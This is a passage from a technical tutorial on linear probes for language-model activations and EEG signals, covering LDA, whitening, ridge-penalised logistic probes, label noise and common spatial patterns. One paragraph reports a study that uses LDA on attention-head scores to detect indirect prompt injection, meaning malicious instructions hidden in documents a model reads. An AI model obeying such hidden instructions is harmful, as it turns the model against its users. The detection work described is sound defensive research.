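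A second check compared classifiers at the last layer only. LDA scored 84.7 on Llama and 87.8 on OLMo2, while logistic regression scored 83.1 and 85.9. The LDA directions were also stable, with cosines above 0.97 between training splits. However, each split used 80% of the data, so any two shared about 80% of their training examples, which by itself raises the cosine.

### Whitening and spurious correlations

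The comparison so far covers new examples from the same distribution as the training set. Correcting for covariance can matter more when the training set contains a confound, or spurious correlation.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show why. One coordinate is the true feature, which has mean +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 0.1. A second coordinate carries a spurious attribute at five times the scale, and this attribute agrees with the class in 90% of the training examples. Many further coordinates contain only noise.

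On the first two coordinates, the true mean difference is (2, 8). As a classifier, this direction relies almost entirely on the spurious attribute, so its accuracy is about 90% in training and 50% once the attribute no longer predicts the class. The attribute has the opposite sign in 10% of each class, which gives the spurious coordinate a within-class variance of 9.25, compared with 0.01 for the true feature. LDA divides the mean difference by these variances, giving the weights (200, 0.86). After allowing for the difference in scale, the true feature has 46 times as much influence on the result as the spurious attribute. A theorem by Holstege and colleagues for a probe trained on whitened data gives the same ratio in the limit.

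This protection depends on the examples whose attribute disagrees with their class. Without them, each coordinate would separate the classes by 20 standard deviations, and LDA would rely on both equally. A training set with 50 examples per class would contain about five of these exceptions in each class, so the estimate of their effect would be rough.

A logistic probe has a related bias. Its usual penalty is on the squared length of the weight vector, which becomes ∑vₖ²/λₖ in whitened coordinates v. This penalizes directions with large eigenvalues λₖ less. Whitening the activations first makes the penalty equal in all directions.

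Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on features from image and text networks. In the Waterbirds data, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Whitening raised accuracy in the worst group, for example land birds on water, by 13.5 percentage points compared with the raw features and by 23.6 compared with rescaling each coordinate. So rescaling, which fixes some outlier coordinates, lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points here. Whitening also improved worst-group accuracy on photographs of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender.

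Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words were correlated with contradiction. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not have a large variance there and may be needed for the task. Whitening only counteracts a bias towards high-variance features, whether or not they are spurious. If the property of interest varied widely and the spurious feature had a small, consistent effect, whitening could increase reliance on the spurious feature.

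These experiments estimated the covariance of the two classes together, with non-linear shrinkage. Pooling the classes would not change the LDA direction, because the ¼δδᵀ term it adds to the covariance affects only the length of Σ⁻¹δ.

### When the correction pays

LDA can improve accuracy substantially when the mean difference δ has a sizeable component in a few high-variance directions and useful signal elsewhere. In the worked example on shrinkage, with 40 high-variance directions and 100 examples per class, correcting for Σ raised accuracy from 64% to 90%. If the variances are nearly equal, or δ lies along a single eigenvector of Σ, LDA can only add noise.

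The new data must also have a similar within-class covariance. LDA cancels correlated noise by giving some coordinates weights of opposite sign, and if the correlation changes, the noise no longer cancels. Suppose two coordinates each have a within-class variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the class means differ only in the first coordinate, by 1. LDA uses the weights (1, −0.9) and separates the class means by 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the mean difference direction. If the correlation in the new data is −0.9, LDA's separation falls to 0.54, while the mean difference direction still gives 1.

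Kawasaki and Lee (2026) found a failure of this kind in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, where they used LDA to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents that a language model reads. Their features were scores for each attention head, a component that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. Estimating only the variances worked better than estimating the full covariance or the covariances within each layer, even on data of the same kind as the training data. On other data sets, the two richer estimates did no better than chance. A shortage of examples probably contributed as well, since Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and the largest of the four data sets had 1,008 examples before the split into training and test sets.

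A pilot comparison can show whether the correction is likely to help. Qu suggests checking whether a tuned probe does much better than nearest centroid, which would indicate that distances in the raw coordinates are misleading, but has not tested this as a rule. A more direct test is to compare the mean difference with shrinkage LDA on the same held-out examples. The precision of this test depends on how often the two methods disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 10 of 100 examples, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gain like the one from 64% to 90%, but not a gain of half a point, as in HERALD.

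## Logistic probes and the strength of their penalty

Logistic regression is the usual linear probe for language-model activations. It adjusts its weights directly to predict the labels, without the covariance estimate that linear discriminant analysis requires. When coordinates outnumber examples, the direction it finds depends heavily on how strongly long weight vectors are penalized.

### The logistic loss

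A logistic probe has a weight vector w and an offset b. It gives an activation x the score wᵀx + b, then turns the score into a probability of the positive class with the logistic function

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin of example i is yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b), which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. Training minimises the logistic loss,

L(w, b) = (1/N) ∑ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b))).

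An example with a margin of 0 adds 0.69 to the sum, one with a margin of 3 adds 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 adds 3.05. The loss therefore depends mostly on examples that are misclassified or close to the threshold.

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the true log odds are linear in x with weights Σ⁻¹δ. Logistic regression then finds the same direction as LDA given unlimited data, but the two can differ when there are few examples.

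### Fitting arbitrary labels

A linear probe can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points in d dimensions if the points are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie on one hyperplane. Setting each example's score equal to its label, wᵀxᵢ + b = yᵢ, gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the offset. These equations have exactly one solution, whatever the labels. In a plane, for example, a line can separate the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but it can't separate the four corners of a square when only opposite corners share a label.

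A probe with 4,096 coordinates can perfectly fit random labels on 4,097 examples. With only 100 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses the shortest weight vector whose outputs equal the labels to show that data are almost certainly separable when there are many more coordinates than examples.

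Random labels usually remain separable well beyond d + 1 examples. Thomas Cover found that the limit for large d is about 2d, as Candès and Sur (2018) recount in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. By Cover's counting formula, a probe with 4,096 weights and an offset has a 98% chance of fitting 8,000 random labels, but a 1% chance of fitting 8,400.

Candès and Sur extended this result to labels that depend on the activations. They calculated the exact threshold for normally distributed data and found that more examples can be separated as the signal gets stronger. Unequal classes also raise the number that can be separated. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, random labels are separable until d/N falls to 0.255, or about 16,000 examples in the running case. Their simulations with 4,000 examples agreed closely with the theory.

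The covariance does not affect the threshold, because an invertible change of coordinates turns one separating hyperplane into another. Standardising or whitening the activations therefore cannot prevent a perfect fit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from normal data to elliptical distributions. For finite samples, *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) proves that the probability of inseparable data is exponentially small in d when N is close to d and the signal is strong.

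### Weights that grow without limit

If w and b classify every training example correctly with a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31. Doubling w and b doubles every margin and reduces the loss to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite weight vector minimizes it. As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities for the training examples approach 0 and 1, even if the labels are random.

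The direction can still converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the threshold. As w grows, an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate. These are called support vectors. After t steps,

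w(t) ≈ ŵ log t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

The probe's direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, but the distance from the limiting direction has usually fallen only as 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as lengthening the vector while slowly rotating it. The direction of an unpenalised probe therefore depends on when training stops. It also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that methods such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, can approach a different direction.

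In the running case, with 50 examples per class, equal variances and class centres 8 apart, almost every pair of examples is nearly at right angles after centring. All 100 examples are then support vectors, and the maximum-margin direction projects each training class onto a single point. This direction is the same as LDA's with a ridge close to zero, and its cosine with the mean difference is about 0.99. Leaving out the penalty does little harm here, but can do much more when variances are unequal or some labels are wrong.

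### What a ridge penalty changes

A ridge penalty adds a cost for length:

L(w, b) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalised loss equals log 2, or 0.69, at w = 0 and b = 0. Its minimum can be no higher, so the squared length of the best w is at most 2 log 2/λ. With λ = 0.01, the length cannot exceed 11.8.

The penalty also changes the direction. When λ is very large, w stays close to zero and all examples in a class contribute almost equally to the gradient. The solution is then approximately

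w ≈ π(1 − π)δ̂/λ,

where π is the share of positive examples and δ̂ is the mean difference. When λ approaches zero on separable data, the direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, according to a result by Rosset and colleagues that Soudry and colleagues cite. The ridge penalty thus selects a direction on a path between the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction.

To compare directions on this path, split the learned vector into two parts:

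w = au + w⊥,

where u is the true direction, with length one, and w⊥ is at right angles to it. If s is the length of w⊥, the alignment is a/√(a² + s²). A stronger penalty usually shortens both parts. It improves the alignment only if it reduces s by a larger fraction than a. A weak penalty lets the probe use w⊥ to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. A very strong one gives the mean difference, including its noise in high-variance directions, so an intermediate penalty may work best.

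### How scaling changes the penalty

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by ten, a weight vector one tenth as long gives the same scores, but its squared length is a hundred times smaller, so λ must be 100 times larger to give the same solution. This matters when comparing layers or models whose activations have different scales.

Coordinates within one layer can also differ in scale. Suppose two coordinates distinguish the classes equally well, but the first has a standard deviation of 100 and the second 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the first coordinate needs a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 1. The penalty on the second weight is 10,000 times larger, so the probe relies mainly on the first coordinate.

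Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation sⱼ, so the penalty is the same for coordinates that differ only in scale. In the original units, the penalty becomes ∑sⱼ²ωⱼ², where ωⱼ is the weight on the original coordinate. With a very strong penalty, the probe's direction is approximately the mean difference of the standardised coordinates. Converting the weights back to the original units divides by sⱼ again, which makes ωⱼ proportional to δ̂ⱼ/sⱼ², where δ̂ⱼ is the mean difference in the original coordinate. This is approximately LDA with the covariances ignored.

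Standardising treats low-variance coordinates as no less likely to be relevant than high-variance ones. This helps if the high-variance coordinates are irrelevant outliers, but it can amplify noise if the low-variance ones contain no signal.

### A theory of ridge probes

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, analyse how the penalty affects accuracy and alignment in a teacher–student model. The "teacher" is a known rule that generates the labels, and the "student" is the probe that tries to recover it. The model makes the following assumptions:

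- The activations form one cloud of independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal variance, which we can set to 1.
- If Z is an activation's projection onto the true direction, its label is positive with probability p(κZ). A larger κ means a stronger signal.
- N and d grow together, with γ = d/N fixed. The probe has no offset.

The labels are partly random, so even the true direction makes mistakes. With κ = 2, its accuracy is about 78%.

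The derivation reduces a problem with thousands of weights to one with three unknown numbers:

1. Rotate the coordinates so that the first one lies along the true direction. The labels depend only on this coordinate, and all the others are independent noise.
2. Apply the convex Gaussian min–max theorem, which replaces the matrix of noise with two random vectors. The values of a and s in the limit stay the same.
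3. Rewrite the optimisation in terms of a, s and an auxiliary number g.
4. Set the three derivatives to zero.

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let V = aZ₁ + sZ₂. Write p′ for the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p), and η for the solution of η + g·p(η) = V. The three equations are

E[p(−κZ₁)(V − η)²] = γs²/2,

−2κE[p′(κZ₁)η] = γa,

E[2p(−κZ₁)/(1 + g·p′(η))] = 1 − γ + gλ.

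A computer can solve them for any γ, λ and κ. Gao and colleagues adapt this result from earlier work and assume that the solution is unique. The alignment then tends to a/√(a² + s²), and the accuracy tends to

E[p(κZ)Φ(aZ/s) + p(−κZ)(1 − Φ(aZ/s))],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula adds up two ways of being right. For a new activation with true projection Z, the probe's score is aZ plus noise with standard deviation s, so it is positive with probability Φ(aZ/s). The first term covers positive scores on positive examples, and the second covers negative scores on negative ones. Only the ratio a/s affects accuracy, so shrinking both parts equally has no effect.

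When the penalty is very strong, the solution to the equations is a/s = c/√γ, where c = 2κE[p′(κZ)]. For κ = 2, c is about 0.61, which gives the following results.

| Examples, with d = 4,096 | γ | Alignment | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.52 | 63% |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 74% |
| unlimited | 0 | 1 | 78% |

These values also apply to the mean difference, because a very strong penalty gives that direction. The result for 100 examples is much worse than in the running case because the signal is weaker and there is no gap between the classes. The aspect ratio therefore cannot predict accuracy without some estimate of the signal strength.

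Gao and colleagues tested part of the theory on activations from two language models. They trained probes on six fractions of the training data, for three data sets and two layers per model, and compared held-out accuracy with a prediction based on the accuracy formula. The median Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the order of two lists agrees, was 0.86.

This is fairly weak evidence for the theory. Gao and colleagues estimated the equivalent of a/s from the data, so they did not test whether the three equations predict it. They also reported the correlation for each setting at the penalty that made it highest. Each comparison kept d fixed, so the correlation could reflect the ordinary benefit of more examples rather than an effect of d/N. Almost any formula that rises with N would correlate well with accuracy over six sample sizes.

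### The benefit of tuning the penalty

The practical method in *RAPTOR* standardises the coordinates and tries 100 values of the penalty strength λ on a validation set. It then refits the probe on the training and validation data together, using the value that gave the highest validation accuracy. The refit divides this λ by the factor by which the number of examples grew, so the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the summed loss.

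Gao and colleagues compared logistic probes with four other methods on six models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The other methods included xRFM, which is non-linear, and GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution over many directions. The six data sets covered film-review sentiment, city statements, common claims, counterfactual facts, hate speech and sarcastic headlines. Each result is an average over five random splits, with 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

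| Method | Accuracy at the best layer | Average accuracy over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge probe, tuned penalty | 86.64% | 81.85% |
| xRFM | 86.37% | 81.88% |
| GCS | 84.89% | 78.5% |
| Ridge probe, fixed penalty | 83.56% | 78.33% |
| Mean difference | 82.68% | 74.70% |

Tuning λ raised best-layer accuracy by 3.08 points over fixing it at 1/N. The tuned ridge probe beat the mean difference by 3.96 points on average, with gains ranging from about half a point on city statements to about 6 points on hate speech and sarcasm. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from a better direction, because the ridge probe also had standardised coordinates and a fitted offset, while the mean difference used raw coordinates and a threshold halfway between the class means. The mean difference was more stable on average when 20% of the data was removed, although overlap between the remaining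 samples inflates stability scores.

The ridge probe's small lead over xRFM comes entirely from the CounterFact data, where random splits could put statements about the same subject in both the training and test sets. When Gao and colleagues confined each subject to one set, the lead on these data fell from 1.94 points to 0.01. The tuned linear probe thus matched the more complex method but did not clearly beat it.

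Most of these data sets are not very small. Their reported accuracies change in steps that imply test sets of about 300 city statements, 800 counterfactual statements and 1,200 headlines. The final fits would then have used about 1,200, 3,200 and 4,800 examples. With the 100 examples of the running case, the same split would leave 16 for validation. One extra correct answer would change the validation accuracy by about 6 points, so many penalties would tie. The *RAPTOR* procedure breaks ties by choosing the strongest penalty, which is cautious because it moves the direction towards the standardised mean difference.

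Gao and colleagues also checked whether a linear classifier could fit the training data without errors. It did so in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and data set, which confirms that a penalty is needed. Random labels on several of these training sets would probably be separable too, so the result is not evidence that the model represents these properties linearly. The classifier did not always converge, so the data in some of the other 16 combinations may also have been separable.

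### Wrong labels

An unpenalised probe that can fit every example also fits the wrong labels. If 20% of the labels in the running case are reversed, the maximum-margin direction gives each mislabelled example about 1.4 times the weight of a correct one, because the true signal points away from the wrong label. Its alignment falls to 0.28, compared with 0.35 for the mean difference, which weights all examples equally.

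Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, measured the effect in three image networks whose activations have 512 or 1,280 coordinates. They trained probes on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, after changing 20% or 40% of the labels at random. They limited some probes to the leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance in the training activations.

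With correct labels, probes using all or nearly all the coordinates worked best. With 40% wrong labels, the full probe's accuracy on EfficientNet-B0, which has 1,280 coordinates, fell from 88.8% to 49.0%. Restricting the probe to about 60 components raised its accuracy to 85.0%. Restricting it to random subspaces instead gained 27 of those 36 points, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights and the rest from keeping the right directions.

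However, these full probes used the software's default penalty, C = 1. This is equivalent to λ = 1/N, the same rule as the fixed penalty in the language-model benchmark. When Wang and Zhang tuned the penalty on 1,000 correctly labelled images, the full probe beat the truncated ones in all six noisy settings. On EfficientNet-B0 with 40% wrong labels, it reached 85.9%, compared with 85.3% when they tuned both the rank and the penalty. The full probe had therefore performed poorly mainly because it was regularised too little, and discarding directions only partly corrected this.

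Truncation was relatively safe in these experiments because the first 40 components contained at least 98.5% of the squared differences between class means. It could remove much more signal from the concept directions that Acharya and colleagues studied, which tended to have low variance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, truncation gave no benefit at 20% noise and a gain of only 1.7 points at 40%. The experiments also had several examples per coordinate and a clean validation set, and someone with 100 labelled texts would have neither.

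### Early stopping and sparse penalties

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a strong ridge penalty. If w starts at zero and the classes are balanced, the first step is proportional to the difference between the class means. Later steps move towards the maximum-margin direction, so taking more steps is like weakening the penalty. Adam's first step instead changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down, which discards how much the means differ in each coordinate.

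Ridge and early-stopped gradient descent can be compared analytically for linear regression with a squared loss. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν, ridge with constant k keeps a fraction ν/(ν + k) of the unpenalised solution, while gradient descent with step size h keeps 1 − (1 − hν)^t after t steps. Both keep most of the solution where the variance is high and shrink it where the variance is low. Lolas proves that no rule that rescales the solution separately along each eigenvector does better than ridge with the best constant when the true weights are independent and have equal variance. But early stopping can improve a ridge fit whose penalty is too weak. The proof does not cover the logistic loss.

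Validation loss can be a misleading guide to when to stop training because, as Soudry and colleagues point out, a probe can keep improving while its validation loss rises. Once w is long, the loss on a misclassified example grows in proportion to w's length, even if the direction is getting better. Validation accuracy does not have this problem, but it is a coarse measure when there are few examples. A tuned ridge penalty is easier to reproduce than early stopping because, if the optimiser converges, the solution does not depend on the optimiser or the number of steps.

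A sparse penalty replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute weights, ∑|wⱼ|. It sets many weights to exactly zero and generally leaves no more non-zero weights than there are examples. If the data are separable, weakening the penalty towards zero makes the solution approach a different maximum-margin direction, which minimises ∑|wⱼ| while giving every example a margin of at least 1.

Whether a sparse probe helps depends on how the signal is spread across coordinates. Suppose the class centres in the running case are 8 apart but differ in only ten coordinates, by about 2.5 in each. The typical error in a coordinate's mean difference is 0.2, so those ten stand out from the other 4,086. Keeping only their mean differences gives an alignment above 0.99, compared with 0.53 for the full mean difference. If the same distance is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, a probe with 100 non-zero weights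 cannot have an alignment above 0.16, even with the best possible weights.

Sparsity also depends on the axes, so rotating the activations can turn a sparse direction into a dense one. Ridge gives the same answer after any rotation, so it is the safer default unless there is reason to expect a property to occupy only a few coordinates. The benchmark in *RAPTOR* includes no sparse probe, so its results don't show how often properties do.

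## Common spatial patterns

Common spatial patterns (CSP) looks only for a difference in variance between classes, whereas the estimators described so far look for a difference between class means. The method comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Most of the evidence on how CSP behaves in small samples also comes from EEG.

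### Why imagined movement changes the variance

When a hand is at rest, the part of the motor cortex that controls it produces a rhythm of about 8 to 14 Hz. Moving the hand, or imagining moving it, weakens this rhythm. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka et al., 2008) describes brain–computer interfaces that use this effect. A person imagines moving the left or right hand, and a computer infers which from the EEG and moves a cursor.

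The mean voltage doesn't distinguish the two classes, because an oscillation around zero averages to zero however strong it is. Once the signal is filtered to the relevant frequencies, its variance over a few seconds equals its power. The classes therefore have the same mean but different covariances, so LDA on the raw voltages can't separate them.

No single electrode isolates the rhythm, because tissue and bone blur the signals. In a simulation that Blankertz and colleagues cite, only half of the signal at an electrode came from sources within 3 cm. The visual cortex also produces a stronger rhythm at similar frequencies. In one recording, a raw electrode showed a single peak near 9 Hz, which hardly differed between left-hand and right-hand imagery. CSP found a weighted combination of electrodes that showed a second peak near 12 Hz, which differed strongly between the two.

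### The derivation

A trial is a recording of a few seconds during which the person imagines one movement. With d electrodes, each trial gives a d × d covariance matrix of its time samples. Averaging these matrices over the trials of each class gives S₊ for the left hand and S₋ for the right. If w holds one weight per electrode, the weighted signal has variance wᵀS₊w in the first class and wᵀS₋w in the second. CSP looks for the w that makes the ratio

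J(w) = (wᵀS₊w)/(wᵀS₋w)

as large or as small as possible. Doubling w does not change J, so we can require wᵀS₋w = 1 and look for the extremes of wᵀS₊w. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the gradient of wᵀS₊w − λ(wᵀS₋w − 1) has to be zero, which gives

S₊w = λS₋w.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which becomes an ordinary one if S₋ is the identity. Multiplying both sides on the left by wᵀ shows that λ = J(w), so each eigenvalue is the variance ratio along its eigenvector.

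The same solution can be reached by whitening and then rotating, and the full procedure is as follows:

1. Compute P = (S₊ + S₋)^(−1/2) and multiply the signals by it. The new class covariances, PS₊P and PS₋P, add up to the identity.
2. Find the eigenvectors u of PS₊P. If u has eigenvalue μ there, it is also an eigenvector of PS₋P, with eigenvalue 1 − μ.
3. Convert each u back to the original channels with w = Pu. Its variance ratio is λ = μ/(1 − μ).
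4. Keep a few directions with μ close to 1 and a few with μ close to 0. A value near 0.5 means that the classes have similar variance.
5. Project each trial onto the chosen directions, take the logarithm of each variance, and train a classifier on these numbers.

Blankertz and colleagues find that three directions from each end of the eigenvalue spectrum are often satisfactory when LDA is the classifier. With only six features, LDA's covariance matrix is easy to estimate, but the small-sample problem now affects the choice of directions.

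### A two-channel example

Suppose the left motor cortex produces a rhythm L and the right motor cortex a rhythm R, independently of each other. During left-hand imagery, L has variance 4 and R has variance 1. During right-hand imagery, the variances are the other way round. Two electrodes each record a mixture, x₁ = 2L + R and x₂ = L + 2R. The class covariances are then

S₊ with rows (17, 10) and (10, 8), and S₋ with rows (8, 10) and (10, 17).

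On the first electrode alone, the variance ratio is 17/8, or about 2.1. The CSP eigenvalues are the solutions of 4λ² − 17λ + 4 = 0, which are 4 and 1/4. For λ = 4 the direction is (2, −1), which cancels R because 2x₁ − x₂ = 3L. The variance along it is 36 in the first class and 9 in the second. For λ = 1/4 the direction is (−1, 2), which isolates R.

Whitening gives the same result. The sum S₊ + S₋ has eigenvalue 45 along (1, 1) and 5 along (1, −1). After rescaling along both of these axes, the left-hand covariance has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), and the right-hand one has −0.3 in place of 0.3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees then gives a variance of 0.8 for one class and 0.2 for the other along each axis, a ratio of 4.

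Subtracting the covariance matrices works less well than CSP because it does not account for the activity that the classes share. S₊ − S₋ has 9 and −9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its eigenvectors are the raw electrodes, which give a variance ratio of only 2.1. The direction (2, −1) is only good for reading out L, although changes in L shift the electrode readings along (2, 1).

A classifier also needs enough samples per trial to measure the variances. With one time sample, the best rule compares the sizes of the two projections and is right 70% of the time. With 20 independent samples per trial, a rule that compares the two variances is right more than 99% of the time.

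### How CSP overfits

CSP searches all directions for the most extreme ratio, so it finds one even in noise. Suppose both classes have the same covariance, and γ is the number of channels divided by the number of independent samples per class. When both numbers are large and γ is below 1, random-matrix theory puts the largest ratio at about

[(1 + √(γ(2 − γ)))/(1 − γ)]².

With 64 channels and 640 samples per class, γ is 0.1, the largest ratio is about 2.5, and the smallest is about 1/2.5. On new data, both would be about 1. The largest ratio falls to 1.3 with 6,400 samples per class and rises to about 14 with 128.

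A real difference can still be found if it is large enough. At γ = 0.1, a direction can be distinguished from noise if its true ratio exceeds about 1.6 (the square root of 2.5). A true ratio of 4 appears as about 4.8.

If one class has fewer samples than channels, some directions have no variance in that class, so the largest ratio is infinite. If the two classes together have fewer samples than channels, whitening turns the samples into perpendicular vectors of equal length. The two classes then occupy separate subspaces, so every direction is at one extreme or the other. With 64 channels and 30 samples per class, 30 directions have variance only in the first class and 30 only in the second. Randomly reassigning the labels would give the same result. The directions at each end are tied, so rounding errors determine which three the software returns, as in the tied methods that Qu examined.

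A trial contains far fewer independent samples than recorded ones. A signal filtered to 8–30 Hz contains at most about 44 independent values per second, whatever the sampling rate, so a two-second trial provides at most 88. The 640 samples in the example would therefore require at least eight trials per class. The strength of the rhythm also drifts between trials, which further reduces the effective number of samples. In *Regularized Common Spatial Pattern With Aggregation for EEG Classification in Small-Sample Setting*, Lu, Eng and colleagues (2010) also call the time points in a trial "highly dependent" and say that reliable classification still needs many trials.

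Overfitting can also bias the evaluation. CSP uses the labels, so each cross-validation split needs its own directions, computed only from the training data. Blankertz and colleagues warn that computing them once from all the data can make the error rate look much lower than it is.

### Two ways to regularise CSP

Lotte and Guan (2011), in *Regularizing Common Spatial Patterns to Improve BCI Designs*, sort the remedies into two families. The first improves the covariance estimates before CSP uses them. Apart from a scaling constant, each class covariance S becomes

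(1 − θ)[(1 − β)S + βG] + θI.

The weight θ shrinks the estimate towards the identity, as in the earlier section on shrinkage. The weight β moves it towards a generic matrix G, usually computed from other people's recordings of the same imagined movement.

The second family leaves the covariances alone and penalises undesirable directions. It maximises

(wᵀS₊w)/(wᵀS₋w + αwᵀKw),

where K determines which directions count as undesirable. The best w is the top eigenvector of (S₋ + αK)⁻¹S₊. The smallest eigenvalues are no longer useful, because minimising this ratio would favour a large penalty. The directions for the other class come from solving the problem again with S₊ and S₋ exchanged.

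When K is the identity, this is a ridge penalty, also called Tikhonov regularisation. In effect, it adds α to every variance in the denominator, whereas shrinkage adds a constant to both class variances. Suppose one direction has variances 10 and 5 in the two classes and another has 0.04 and 0.01. The variance ratios are 2 and 4, so CSP ranks the second direction higher. Adding 1 to both class variances changes the ratios to 1.8 and 1.03, and adding 1 only to the denominator changes them to 1.7 and 0.04. Both methods therefore rank the higher-variance direction first, which helps if the low-variance directions contain mostly noise.

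Lotte and Guan compared plain CSP with ten regularised versions on recordings from 17 people in three public data sets:

- Five people imagined moving the right hand or a foot, with 118 electrodes and between 28 and 224 training trials.
- Three people imagined moving the left or right hand, with 60 electrodes and 60 or 90 training trials.
- Nine people did the same task with 22 electrodes and 144 training trials.

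Every version used frequencies of 8–30 Hz, a two-second window, three pairs of directions and LDA. Tenfold cross-validation on the training trials set all the weights except the one given by the Ledoit–Wolf formula.

| What the version adds | Family | Better than plain CSP? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, Ledoit–Wolf weight | covariance | no |
| Identity, one cross-validated weight | covariance | yes |
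| Identity, a separate weight for each class | covariance | yes |
| Other people's covariances, weighted by number of trials | covariance | yes |
| Other people's covariances, weighted by similarity | covariance | no |
| Identity and other people's covariances | covariance | yes |
| Covariances of selected people | covariance | yes |
| Tikhonov penalty | objective | yes |
| Tikhonov penalty, different for each electrode | objective | yes |
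| Penalty on unequal weights for neighbouring electrodes | objective | yes |

The best versions raised mean accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points and median accuracy by almost 10. The mean is more reliable, since the median of 17 people is one person's score. Accuracy improved mostly for people for whom plain CSP worked badly, and hardly changed for those for whom it already worked well.

The Tikhonov penalty that was weaker for electrodes with large weights in other people's CSP directions had the highest mean and median. The plain Tikhonov penalty did almost as well without outside data, and was the only version significantly better than plain CSP. With 17 people, real gains from other versions may not have reached significance.

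Penalising the objective generally worked better than regularising the covariances. Lotte and Guan suggest that this is because a penalty improves the directions directly, while a better covariance estimate does so only indirectly. The search ranges may also have contributed, since cross-validation could choose penalties as weak as 10⁻¹⁰ but no non-zero shrinkage weight below 0.1. Combining a penalty with covariance regularisation did not beat the corresponding single method.

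The Ledoit–Wolf weight may have failed because correlated time points, like pooled tokens, make the formula shrink the covariance estimate too little. Lotte and Guan note that the same method had significantly beaten plain CSP in their earlier work with small training sets.

For a few people, regularised versions scored lower than plain CSP, even though cross-validation could have chosen little or no regularisation. Lotte and Guan suspect that EEG signals change between the training and test recordings, which would make cross-validation a poor way to choose the amount of regularisation.

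The size of the gain varies in other comparisons. Lotte and Guan (2010), in *Spatially Regularized Common Spatial Patterns for EEG Classification*, tested the penalty on unequal neighbouring weights with 14 people and found accuracy gains of around 10% for those with poor CSP results. In a table of results for ten people in *EEG feature comparison and classification of simple and compound limb motor imagery*, multi-class CSP averaged 70.07% and a version labelled sTRCSP averaged 70.43%, scoring higher for only five people.

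Replacing the variance ratio with an objective closer to classification can also help. *Optimizing spatial filters for BCI* compares CSP with a margin-maximising method on data from five people. With 100 training trials, the average error was 23% for CSP and 18% for the margin-maximising method. With 200 trials, the errors were 19% and 15.6%, so the margin-maximising method did slightly better with 100 trials than CSP did with 200.

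Users may have to turn on regularisation themselves. By default, CSP in version 1.2 of MNE, a software package for analysing brain signals, uses unregularised covariance estimates and keeps four directions. The documentation recommends choosing the number of directions by cross-validation.

### Borrowing data from other people

Recording enough trials from each new user is tedious, so several groups have tried to reuse old recordings. Lotte and Guan (2010), in *Learning from Other Subjects Helps Reducing Brain-Computer Interface Calibration Time*, shrank each covariance towards the average covariance of selected other people, and did the same for the class means and covariance in the LDA classifier.

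The method sets the weight on other people's data without cross-validating candidate weights. It compares two systems on the new user's trials, one trained on that user's data and the other on data from the selected other people. The weight is the second system's accuracy minus the first's, divided by the gap between chance and 100%. For example, if chance is 50%, the first system scores 60% and the second scores 80%, the weight is 20/50, or 0.4. If the first system is at least as accurate as the second, the weight is zero.

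In nine people recorded with 22 electrodes, this raised average accuracy by nearly 10% with ten trials per class, but the gain disappeared with 72. Ten trials with borrowed data were about as good as 30 without it, and 20 with borrowed data were as good as 40 without it. Averaged over all training sizes, the method also did significantly better than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which used only the new user's data.

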